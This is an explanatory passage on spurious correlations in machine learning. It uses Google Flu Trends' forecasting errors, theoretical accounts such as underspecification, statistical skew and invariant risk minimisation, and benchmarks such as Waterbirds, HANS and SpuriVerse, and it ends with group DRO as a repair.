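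Lazer and colleagues argue that the odds of finding unrelated terms were high because Google had matched 50 million searches to only 1,152 points. These two numbers alone don't explain the problem. By the calculation above, if the points had been independent, the best unrelated search would have had a correlation of about 0.17, whereas the finished model reached 0.90 on the data used to fit it. The argument works because the points were far from independent. Neighbouring weeks resembled each other, the nine regions had their flu seasons at about the same time, and the 128 weeks covered only four winters. The argument is also more convincing for searches that matched because they followed the same seasons as flu, such as those about basketball, than for searches that matched by luck.

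### The 2009 pandemic

In the spring of 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1, reached the United States, and flu spread outside its usual winter season. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, compared the original model with a revised one that Google launched in September 2009. The typical error in the table is the root mean square error, in percentage points of doctor visits.

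| Period | Original: correlation | Original: typical error | Revised: correlation | Revised: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2003 to March 2009 | 0.91 | 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.5 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.92 | 2.3 | 0.99 | 0.7 |

Lazer and colleagues' claim that Flu Trends completely missed the pandemic is fair only for the first wave. In the second, the original model's estimates rose and fell with the official figures and peaked in the same week. But they were much too low, and their typical error was the largest of the three periods despite the high correlation. Correlation only measures whether two series move together, so a model's estimates can correlate closely with the official figures while greatly understating the number of sick people.

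The main reason seems to be that the original model relied heavily on searches for complications of flu and their symptoms, such as pneumonia and bronchitis, which made up 48% of its search volume. These searches had followed flu closely before the pandemic. During it, searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked flu closely, but searches for the symptoms of bronchitis and pneumonia were well below the level expected from the official figures. Cook and colleagues suggest that people searched less for complications, and that they may use different words when they fall ill in summer. Lazer and colleagues call the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Bronchitis and pneumonia also have causes other than flu, many of them more common in winter, so the model may partly have been following the season.

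For the revised model, Google added data from the first months of the pandemic and repeated the selection, which produced about 160 terms instead of about 40. Flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of the search volume, and complications fell to 17%. A few months of data in which the cue and the core feature diverged were enough to change what the model relied on.

The revised model's results in the table are less impressive than they look, because Google used data from the whole first wave and the start of the second to build it. The correlation of 0.95 therefore measures how well the model fitted known data. Only the estimates from late September onwards were real predictions. Cook and colleagues also left out two weeks in April and May because of the heavy media attention.

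The official figures were also imperfect because they were based on doctor visits, which are a proxy for infections. There is some evidence that people with mild symptoms saw a doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, so the relationship between searches and visits could have changed even if people had searched as before.

### Two years of overestimates

The revised model made the opposite error and overestimated flu. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Flu Trends was estimating more than twice the CDC's percentage of doctor visits for flu-like illness. Lazer and colleagues found that the estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013, and that they exceeded the official level by more than 50% in the 2011–2012 season.

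The usual explanation at the time was that alarming media coverage during the 2012–2013 season may have led healthy people to search for flu, a risk that Ginsberg and colleagues had mentioned in 2009. Lazer and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but they point out that the model's estimates had stayed accurate during other scares, including the bird flu scare of 2005–2006. One season's panic also can't explain errors that began more than a year earlier.

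They think changes to Google's search engine are a more likely cause. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting additional searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or a cough. Both changes could lead one sick person to make several flu-related searches. Flu Trends converted searches into doctor visits at a fixed rate, so it would have counted the extra searches as extra illness. If $\beta_1$ was close to 1, a 50% rise in flu searches per patient would have raised the estimate by about 50%.

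The timing and direction of the errors are both consistent with the search engine having caused them. If the model had contained only terms that once matched flu by luck, we would expect its estimates to be too low about as often as too high. They were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each week's error predicted the next and the misses weren't independent. Still, something seems to have pushed the estimates up for a long time. Lazer and colleagues also found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. Google never published the model's list of terms, so they couldn't confirm that it used those searches. The explanation is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

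Unlike the explanation for 2009, this one involves searches that carried real information about flu, such as someone with a fever searching for "flu symptoms". Even the most careful check in 2009 would not have excluded that search as unrelated. Google's engineers later changed the relationship between such searches and flu for commercial reasons.

### Correcting the estimates with official data

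Comparing the estimates with the CDC's reports could have revealed the error within weeks. The reports were grounded feedback in the sense used here, because neither Google nor its model determined how many patients doctors saw. Google used them to build the model in 2008 and again in 2009, but the system did not use its recent errors to correct new estimates. Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its models every year, but according to Lazer and colleagues, the 2009 version ran in the United States until Google announced a few changes in October 2013.

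Lazer and colleagues tested how much such an adjustment would have helped. They compared three ways of estimating current flu levels on data not used to fit the models. They measured the mean absolute error, the average size of the errors regardless of direction.

| Method | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| Flu Trends alone | 0.486 |
| Older CDC data, with an adjustment for the time of year | 0.311 |
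| Flu Trends combined with older CDC data and its own recent errors | 0.232 |

All the differences were statistically significant. The first two rows show that a simple projection from old reports had an error about a third smaller than that of Flu Trends. Even three-week-old official data did better than Google's current estimates. A 2010 study had already found that Flu Trends was not much more accurate than a fairly simple projection from two-week-old data.

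The last row is more favourable to Flu Trends. Adding it to the official data reduced the error by a further quarter, so the searches contained information that the old reports lacked. A consistent bias is easy to remove once you know about it. Suppose Flu Trends had estimated 6% in several recent weeks for which the CDC later reported 4%. If its estimate then rose to 9%, a sensible correction would scale this down to 6%. The corrected estimate would still show the sudden rise, which the old reports couldn't. Ginsberg and colleagues had said they didn't design the system to replace traditional surveillance.

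*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, the critics' evaluation of the season after the October 2013 changes, still found fault with the system. Google stopped publishing current estimates in August 2015. Later models were corrected regularly. ARGO, which researchers at Harvard published in 2015, refits its weights every week using recent official reports and search data, so a search term that stops following flu gradually loses its influence.

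Regular refitting works best when the relationship between searches and illness changes slowly compared with the delay in the official reports. It could have removed most of a bias that lasted two years. But in the spring of 2009, people's searches changed within weeks, and a regularly refitted model could not have begun to adjust until the first reports on the pandemic arrived.

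## Why training data alone cannot separate a cue from the real feature

Google's engineers tested Flu Trends on 42 weeks of fresh data, but the test could not distinguish searches that followed flu from searches that followed winter. The same problem arises whenever a cue and a core feature go together throughout the available data, because a model can use either and get the same score. Several theoretical results describe what happens in this case, and they differ mainly in how well they assume the core feature predicts the label.

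### Many models with the same score

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. If $N$ is the population, $S$ the number of people who can still catch the disease and $I$ the number infected, then

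$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

At first almost everyone can catch the disease, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. We can estimate this rate from early case counts, but not $\beta$ and $D$ separately. A disease with $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.1 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. Under the same equations, about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic, and about 1.5% at the peak of the second.

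D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from these equations, so the form of the model was exactly right. The forecast still depended on which value of $D$ the fitting procedure happened to start from. Epidemiologists deal with this by using other measurements, such as how the virus develops in patients, which helps determine $D$, and how often people meet, which helps determine $\beta$.

Neural networks have the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed, the number that controls the random choices in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary images barely predicted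 its score on the pixelated ones.

A test with the language model BERT came closer to measuring reliance on a cue. Researchers trained 100 versions to judge how similar two sentences are, and each version's judgements had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's. They then compared how strongly each version associated various occupations with women against the share of those jobs held by women in the United States. This correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Versions that performed almost equally well on the task therefore relied on gender to very different degrees.

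Linear models have this problem too. Many genetic variants occur together so regularly that one can replace another in a model with little effect on its accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from different choices among such variants, using data from mostly British people. All of them did about equally well on other British participants. But a predictor's accuracy on those participants was only weakly correlated (0.135) with its accuracy on participants classed as non-British.

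Underspecification explains why identically trained models can fail in different ways. It doesn't explain why training so often favours the cue, since an arbitrary choice would favour the core feature just as often. One possible reason is that the cue predicts the label better than the core feature does in the training data.

### When the cue predicts better

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) builds such a case from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The paper reverses a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time. It then colours each training image red or green to match the label, with some exceptions. The colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, or 85% on average, but only 10% of the time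 in the test data.

The best possible predictor for the training data follows from the rules of probability. Let $s$ be $+1$ if the shape suggests the label 5 to 9 and $-1$ if it suggests 0 to 4, and let $c$ be the same for colour. The errors in shape and colour are independent once the label is known, so their evidence adds up when we express it as log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. If the two labels are equally common, then

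$$\ln\frac{P(\text{5 to 9})}{P(\text{0 to 4})} = s\,\ln\frac{0.75}{0.25} + c\,\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} \approx 1.10\,s + 1.73\,c$$

Colour has a larger weight than shape, so it determines the answer whenever the two disagree. The best predictor uses shape only to adjust its confidence. Its accuracy therefore equals the accuracy of colour alone, which falls from 85% in the training data to 10% in the test data.

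| | Share of training images | Colour is right | Share of test images | Colour is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour agree | 67.5% | 94% | 30% | 25% |
| Shape and colour disagree | 32.5% | 65% | 70% | 4% |
| All images | 100% | 85% | 100% | 10% |

Using colour makes the training loss much lower. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, the best predictor on the training data uses colour and has an average loss of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for a predictor that uses only shape. On the test data, the shape predictor's loss stays at 0.56, while the loss of the predictor that uses colour rises to 1.38, twice the loss from giving each answer a probability of 50%.

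The network that Arjovsky and colleagues trained came close to this, with an accuracy of 87.4% on the training data and 17.1% on the test data. A rule based only on shape group and colour has an expected training accuracy of at most 85%, so the network had probably also memorised some individual images. The test score suggests that it followed shape on some images where an ideal predictor would have followed colour.

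D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of failure structural, because the model that best fits the training data is the wrong one to use later. They cite a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The surgeons may have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so even a model that used all the information in the spot itself could have improved its training score by using the ink.

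The calculation depends on the core feature being unreliable. If shape agreed with the label 90% of the time, its weight would be 2.20 and the predictor would follow shape, although colour would still affect its confidence. If shape agreed every time, colour would add no information and the best predictor would ignore it. In Waterbirds, a bird's body should determine its label almost perfectly. Yet the ordinary model's worst-group accuracy was only 60%, which this calculation can't explain.

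### When the core feature predicts perfectly

Other explanations concern how gradient descent reaches a solution. One is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple rules. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) describes work by Shah and colleagues (2020) in which the cue and the core feature both predict the label perfectly, but the cue is simpler. For example, separating the classes might take only a straight line using the cue but a complicated curve using the core feature. Gradient descent then tends to produce a network that relies on the cue. This fits many known shortcuts, such as classifying birds by the colour of the background, which is easier to detect than a bird's build. This explanation doesn't apply when the core feature is equally simple.

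In gradient starvation, a model learns one feature more slowly because it can already classify the examples using another. With the usual loss, an example's influence on training is proportional to one minus the probability that the model gives the right answer, so an example at 50% has fifty times the influence of one at 99%. Once the model can classify a duck from the lake behind it, the picture contributes very little to learning what a duck looks like. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for a case in which common features slow the learning of rarer ones.

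Pezeshki and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They trained a network to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network learned a boundary that used both coordinates. After a slight shift of the points, a straight line could separate them, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard methods against overfitting didn't change this. The explanation assumes that the model learns the cue first and that the cue is enough to classify most examples.

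Nagarajan and colleagues asked whether models would use a cue even without such advantages. They studied tasks in which the core feature always predicts the label, the cue predicts it only some of the time, and both are equally easy to detect. They found two reasons models still use the cue, which they call statistical skew and geometric skew.

Statistical skew can be worked out exactly in a very small version of the problem. Suppose each picture has only two properties, both equal to $+1$ or $-1$. The core feature always equals the label, and the cue equals it with probability $p$. The model adds them up with weights $a$ for the core feature and $b$ for the cue, both starting at zero. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, $e^{-m}$, where $m$ is the model's score in favour of the right label, because it behaves much like the usual loss but is easier to solve. The score is $a+b$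 when the cue agrees with the label and $a-b$ when it doesn't, so the average loss is

$$L = p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

Gradient descent with very small steps changes each weight at the rate at which this lowers the loss:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = p\,e^{-(a+b)} + (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = p\,e^{-(a+b)} - (1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

At the start both exponentials equal 1, so $a$ grows at a rate of 1 and $b$ at a rate of $2p-1$. If the cue agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds, it gains weight at 90% of the speed of the core feature. Adding and subtracting the two equations separates them:

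$$\frac{d(a+b)}{dt} = 2p\,e^{-(a+b)}, \qquad \frac{d(a-b)}{dt} = 2(1-p)\,e^{-(a-b)}$$

Their solutions are $a+b = \ln(1+2pt)$ and $a-b = \ln(1+2(1-p)t)$. The weight of the cue is half the difference between them:

$$b = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+2pt}{1+2(1-p)t} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The cue's weight rises towards a limit and never falls. The core feature becomes more important only because its own weight keeps growing, and this growth is logarithmic. The table gives the values for $p = 0.95$.

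| Training time $t$ | Core weight $a$ | Cue weight $b$ | Ratio $b/a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 3.83 | 1.43 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 6.08 | 1.47 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.99 | 1.47 | 0.11 |

So a model can learn a cue it doesn't need and take a very long time to stop relying on it. But $a-b$ is always positive once training begins, so this model classifies every training picture correctly, including those with a misleading cue. It makes mistakes when the core feature is fainter than usual. At $t = 100$, a waterbird on land whose core feature had a strength of 0.3 instead of 1 would score $0.3 \times 3.83 - 1.43 = -0.28$, and the model would classify it as a landbird.

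Geometric skew involves such faint examples in the training data itself. If a straight line can separate the training data, gradient descent on a linear model approaches the maximum-margin classifier as training continues indefinitely. This is the classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 for the right label. In the example above, it has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so it ignores the cue.

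Now suppose that most waterbirds have a core feature of strength 1, but a few that are hard to recognise have a strength of 0.2. The small group of waterbirds on land happens to contain none of the hard ones, so they all appear on water, and landbirds mirror this pattern. The classifier must satisfy $0.2a + b \geq 1$ for a hard waterbird on water and $a - b \geq 1$ for an ordinary waterbird on land. Without the cue it needs $a = 5$, so the sum of the squared weights is 25. With the cue, the smallest possible sum is about 3.2, at $a = 5/3$ and $b = 2/3$. These weights give a hard waterbird on land a score of $0.2 \times 5/3 - 2/3 = -1/3$, which is wrong, although the core feature alone would have classified every bird correctly.

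Nagarajan and colleagues found that the weights needed to separate real images by the core feature grow with the number of images, probably because larger sets contain more of the rare, difficult cases. A majority group therefore often needs larger weights than a small minority group. A model can keep its weights small by using the cue for the majority and the core feature for the rest.

To test whether statistical skew also affects neural networks, researchers started with a set in which each image appeared once with a matching cue and once with a misleading one. They then repeated the matching images until these outnumbered the misleading ones ten to one. Repetition adds no new images, so it can't create geometric skew, but networks trained on the repeated set still relied more on the cue.

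For linear models on these simple tasks, Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that reliance on the cue disappears when neither skew is present. In the equations above, $b$ likewise stays at zero when $p$ is 0.5. There is no such proof for deep networks on real photographs, where Nagarajan and colleagues expect further causes of reliance on the cue. Balancing the data would also require knowing which property is the cue.

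### Information from several environments

Training data from a single source can't supply that knowledge. Imagine a second researcher who wants to classify the coloured digits by ink colour and regards shape as the distraction. Both researchers could have the same images and labels. A learning algorithm would then give them the same model, even though they want different answers when colour and shape indicate different labels. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes experiments with this reversal, in which colour is the stable property and the digit is not.

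Looking inside the model doesn't by itself remove the ambiguity. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* describes a translation model whose training data contain no female doctors and no men who aren't doctors. A neuron that leads the model to choose a masculine word could represent "doctor" or "male", and no example from those data would distinguish the two.

An intervention can separate the cue from the real feature. If someone recolours the digits at random and keeps the labels, colour agrees with the label half the time, so its log-odds weight becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5) = 0$, while the weight of shape stays at 1.10. This works well if we already suspect colour and can change it without changing the right answer. It is harder with hospital scans, where the cue may be unknown.

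Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a method that doesn't require anyone to name the cue. It needs data from several environments, meaning sets of data collected under different conditions, such as different hospitals or years, and a record of which environment each example came from. In the coloured digits, the weight of colour is $\ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ in the first environment and $\ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ in the second, while the weight of shape is 1.10 in both. Researchers usually mix the data, which discards this information. The images in MNIST, for instance, came from different groups of writers, and its creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixtures.

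Invariant risk minimisation turns the idea into a training objective. One part of the model, $\Phi$, extracts features from the input, and another, $w$, turns those features into an answer. If $L_e(w,\Phi)$ is the average loss of this combination in environment $e$, the aim is to find

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\; \sum_e L_e(w,\Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad L_e(w,\Phi) \le L_e(v,\Phi) \ \text{ for every } e \text{ and every alternative } v \text{ to } w$$

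The condition requires the same $w$ to make the best use of the features in every environment. Features that contain only shape meet this condition, but features that include colour fail it because the best weight for colour differs between the two environments. A model that extracts nothing also meets the condition, since its output does not depend on the input in any environment, so the objective includes the loss too.

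This problem is very hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

$$\sum_e \left[ L_e(1,\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial L_e(w,\Phi)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2 \right]$$

Here $\Phi$ is the whole model and $w$ is a number that multiplies its scores. The derivative measures whether the model would do better in an environment if it were more or less confident. A rule that uses only colour, with the pooled weight of 1.73, is too confident in the first environment and not confident enough in the second, so its derivatives are about $+0.087$ and $-0.087$. These cancel in ordinary training, but the penalty squares them before adding them, so both count. The shape rule has derivatives of zero in both environments, and once $\lambda$ exceeds about 19, its total loss, including the penalty, is lower than the colour rule's.

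### How many environments are enough

Two environments are enough to identify colour as a cue because it is the only one. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses the case of many cues. It assumes that the core features keep the same relation to the label in every environment, that the relation between the other features and the label changes between environments, and that each environment provides unlimited data. If the input is a linear mixture of all these features and the trained model is also linear, the best solution to the original objective relies only on the core features if and only if there are more environments than independent cues.

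Suppose, for example, that two cues average 1 and 2 for waterbirds in one environment and 2 and 1 in another. Landbirds have the same averages with opposite signs, and the amount of noise is the same throughout. Each cue's relation to the label changes between environments, so each alone would fail the condition. But their sum averages 3 for waterbirds and -3 for landbirds in both, so a model can use it as a stable feature. Adding the sum gives a lower loss than using the core features alone, so training favors it. In a third environment where both cues average 1 for waterbirds, the sum would average 2 and fail the condition, and no other combination of the two cues would pass in all three.

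A photograph may contain hundreds of possible cues, including the background, the lighting and the camera. Yet Nagarajan and colleagues note that most practical collections have no more than three or four environments. Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related result for linear models, which also required the number of environments to grow with the size of the problem. They called this result pessimistic because two environments had often been enough in their experiments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with too few environments, a model can sometimes satisfy the condition using cues alone and still have lower training error than the best model based on core features.

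Their result for non-linear models is worse. They construct a model that uses only the core features on nearly all inputs like those in the training environments, and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on the rest. Its penalty is so small that distinguishing it from a truly invariant model could take a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of cues. In an environment that differs enough from all the training environments, it uses the cues on almost every input. If the cues' relation to the label reverses strongly enough there, its error rate can exceed 97%.

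This proves that such a model exists, but not that training would find it. Still, a low penalty does not guarantee invariance, so the underspecification that the method was meant to remove can return. Experimental results are mixed. The method greatly reduced the reliance on colour in the original test, but *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) found it no better than ordinary training on another set of coloured digits.

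### Whether scale helps

Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that neither more data nor larger models can solve the problem alone. We can learn from observations how often two things occur together, but not, without further assumptions, what would happen if someone changed one of them. Fokoué concludes that virtually all current language models, which learn from observational data, can learn only associations. That seems too strong, because text also contains reports of experiments, from which a model can learn what happened when people intervened.

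Fokoué also gives a theorem that a model relying on spurious features must fail in some environment. This is nearly true by definition, because in the proof a feature counts as spurious if its relation to the label changes in some environment. Fokoué claims in the same theorem that ordinary training will make a model use any spurious correlation in the data, but this doesn't follow when the core feature already predicts the label perfectly and neither skew is present. Fokoué also claims that invariant risk minimisation recovers the causal features if the environments are diverse enough. Given Rosenfeld and colleagues' work, this is a very demanding condition, especially for non-linear models.

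The narrower point about data volume holds for the coloured digits, because that calculation used exact probabilities, which is equivalent to having unlimited data. More images with the same proportions would leave the weights at 1.10 and 1.73. A larger model couldn't beat the best predictor on such data, so it would also do best by following colour.

Scale may help more when the core feature is reliable. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their image experiment with a bigger network first trained on a much larger collection of photographs. They tested both networks on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. Average accuracy rose from 26% to 52%, and the share of images on which two copies gave different answers fell from 51% to 25%. Even so, copies of the bigger network gave different answers about four times as often on ObjectNet as on ordinary test images.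 These networks date from 2020, so the figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in current models.

A larger collection can also contain a different mix of pictures. The two-feature equations above include the proportion $p$ of pictures in which the cue agrees with the label, but not the number of pictures. Doubling a collection while $p$ stays at 0.95 leaves the cue's final weight at 1.47. If the new pictures include enough ducks in woods to lower $p$ to 0.80, the weight falls to 0.69.

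## Experiments with planted cues and the repairs tested on them

According to the two-feature equations above, a model should rely more on a cue when the cue agrees with the label more often. Researchers can test this by planting a cue. They choose a property that is irrelevant to the task, make it agree with the label in a fixed share of the training examples, and train a model as usual. Then they test the model on examples where the cue and the core feature point to different answers.

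To build Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto an image of an ocean, a lake, a bamboo forest or a broadleaf forest. Half of the birds in the test set have a background that doesn't match their habitat, compared with 5% in training, so there are enough ducks in forests to measure how well a model classifies them.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, varied the share of images with matching backgrounds and trained the same kind of network on each resulting dataset. They also made versions of the training and test images with plain grey backgrounds.

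| Training images | Worst-group accuracy with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The first three versions differ in how they pair birds with backgrounds, so the pairing must have caused the fall from 91.9% to 38.4%. Cause and effect are harder to establish with ordinary photographs, where the background varies along with the species, the season and the camera.

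The network in the last row learned to classify these birds from images without backgrounds, so it couldn't have learned from those images to associate water with waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was still only 75.2%, about the same as that of the network trained with 95% matching backgrounds. Unfamiliar scenery may have caused its errors, or it may have picked up associations when it was first trained on other photographs. Either way, a low worst-group score isn't enough to prove that a model learned a shortcut from a particular dataset without a comparison such as the first row.

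Experiments with planted cues can't show how common such cues are in other data, because the researchers chose the 95% match between cue and label. Joshi, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild*, point out that the standard image datasets mostly have two classes and one easily learned cue, whereas real data may contain wrong labels and several cues, some harder to learn than others.

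### A test built around a suspected shortcut

Researchers can also leave the training data unchanged and construct only the test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that language models judged whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether it reuses the same words. This rule fails when the first sentence is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the second is "The doctor paid the actor". But in MultiNLI, a standard training set of sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, 2,158 pairs supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it. Even those 261 were weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked, and a model could handle these with another shortcut, treating such pairs as contradictions.

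HANS, the test by McCoy and colleagues, contains 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it, one about unbroken stretches of words and one about complete grammatical units. Each rule gives the right answer for half of its pairs. They chose the vocabulary so that all the sentences were plausible, since otherwise a model might have rejected some for describing something absurd.

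Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, scored well on its ordinary test. On HANS, they nearly always answered that the second sentence followed from the first. They were almost always right when the rules worked, but mostly scored below 10% when the rules failed. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the models weren't merely confused. BERT got 39% of one type of difficult pair right, but 0% of the pairs that swapped subject and object, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge".

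Earlier work had found that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects in other tasks. McCoy and colleagues therefore thought that much of the problem lay in the models' training data, which did too little to teach them to use this ability. Adding pairs like those in HANS to the training set made the failures less severe.

### Recent models

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Waterbirds and HANS measure what a model learns from one training set, while people mostly use current models without training them for a single task. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues therefore started from the mistakes of an already trained model. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures, and it got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o then picked out 1,717 errors that a spurious correlation might explain, and human reviewers agreed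 with 194 of these. One such error is answering that it is raining because someone is holding an umbrella, although the sun is visibly shining.

To check each explanation, the researchers generated ten pictures with the suspected cue and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. They kept the 124 cases in which the cue lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 percentage points or more. The table shows the results for some of the 15 models they tested.

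| Model | Original 124 questions | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.3% | 47.2% | 82.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 41.2% | 76.7% |
| o3 | 31.9% | 50.3% | 85.1% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 50.5% | 83.7% |
| Random guessing | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |

No model scored above 35.0% on the original questions. GPT-4o's score is low partly because the researchers had chosen questions it got wrong. The other models' scores are more informative because they suggest that the same cues mislead models from different companies. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

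The benchmark doesn't measure how often such errors occur. The reviewers accepted 1.7% of GPT-4o's errors as due to spurious correlations, but they saw only the errors that GPT-4o had already attributed to this cause, so the true share could be much higher.

Cues can also enter a model's work after training. A language-model agent, which carries out a task over many steps, may have a memory system that stores notes on past work and retrieves those that seem relevant. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) describes an agent doing simulated household tasks. When the task is to heat something, the system retrieves notes that mention a microwave, and the right action is to go to the microwave. The agent may then go there whenever a note mentions one. The agent also records its own actions in memory, so one mistake can later serve as evidence for repeating it.

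The study tested four memory systems with three language models on four sets of tasks. Its test cases included patterns with a recorded common cause, such as the type of task, and patterns whose common cause was missing from the record, such as a preference the user never stated. The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, on the household tasks.

| Memory system | Accuracy on the original tasks | Reliance on patterns with a recorded cause | Reliance on patterns with an unrecorded cause |
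|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.9% | 10.6% | 7.3% |
| Mem0 | 63.7% | 44.8% | 68.3% |
| G-Memory | 68.9% | 48.3% | 73.7% |
| A-Mem | 76.3% | 39.5% | 61.8% |
| AriGraph | 86.2% | 52.7% | 77.4% |

Some of the increase is built into the comparison, because an agent without memory has no misleading notes to retrieve, so comparing the memory systems with each other is more informative. *The Trap of Trajectory* argues that a system good at finding relevant notes will be equally good at finding misleading ones. AriGraph fits this claim, since it had the highest accuracy and the highest reliance on spurious patterns. But A-Mem was the second most accurate and relied on them least of the four, so the benefit and the harm seem at least partly separable. The study also proposes a correction that adjusts notes when the system stores and retrieves them, and reports that this correction reduced reliance on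 every type of spurious pattern tested without lowering accuracy on clean tasks.

### Training for the worst group

Most research on repairs has used Waterbirds or similar datasets. The most direct approach is to replace the average loss with the loss of the group where the model does worst. Sagawa and colleagues divided the training images into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and trained networks to solve

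$$\min_\theta\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. This is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.01 on birds with matching backgrounds and 2 on the other 5%, while another has a loss of 0.2 on every bird. The first has the lower average loss, at about 0.11, so ordinary training prefers it. Group DRO prefers the second, because its worst loss is 0.2 instead of 2.

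In practice, the algorithm gives each group a weight $q_g$ and updates it repeatedly during training. If $\ell_g$ is the group's current loss and $\eta$ sets the size of the step, the update is in essence

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

Groups with a high loss gain weight, and the network's next adjustment depends more on their images.

Group DRO did not work well at first, because a large network can memorise all 4,795 training images. Its training loss is then close to zero in every group, including the worst, so group DRO has almost nothing left to improve. With standard settings, it reached a worst-group test accuracy of 76.9% on Waterbirds, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities and the spurious cue is gender, both methods scored 41.1%.

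Sagawa and colleagues then penalised large weights so heavily that the network could no longer fit every image. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 84.6% with group DRO but fell to 21.3% with ordinary training. When a network can't fit every image, ordinary training leaves the errors in the smallest groups, where they add least to the average loss.

The smallest groups also showed the largest gap between training and test accuracy. To compensate, the researchers added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss. With $C=2$, which worked best, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%. A wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training in the same search. Average accuracy was 93.5% with group DRO and 97.0% with ordinary training.

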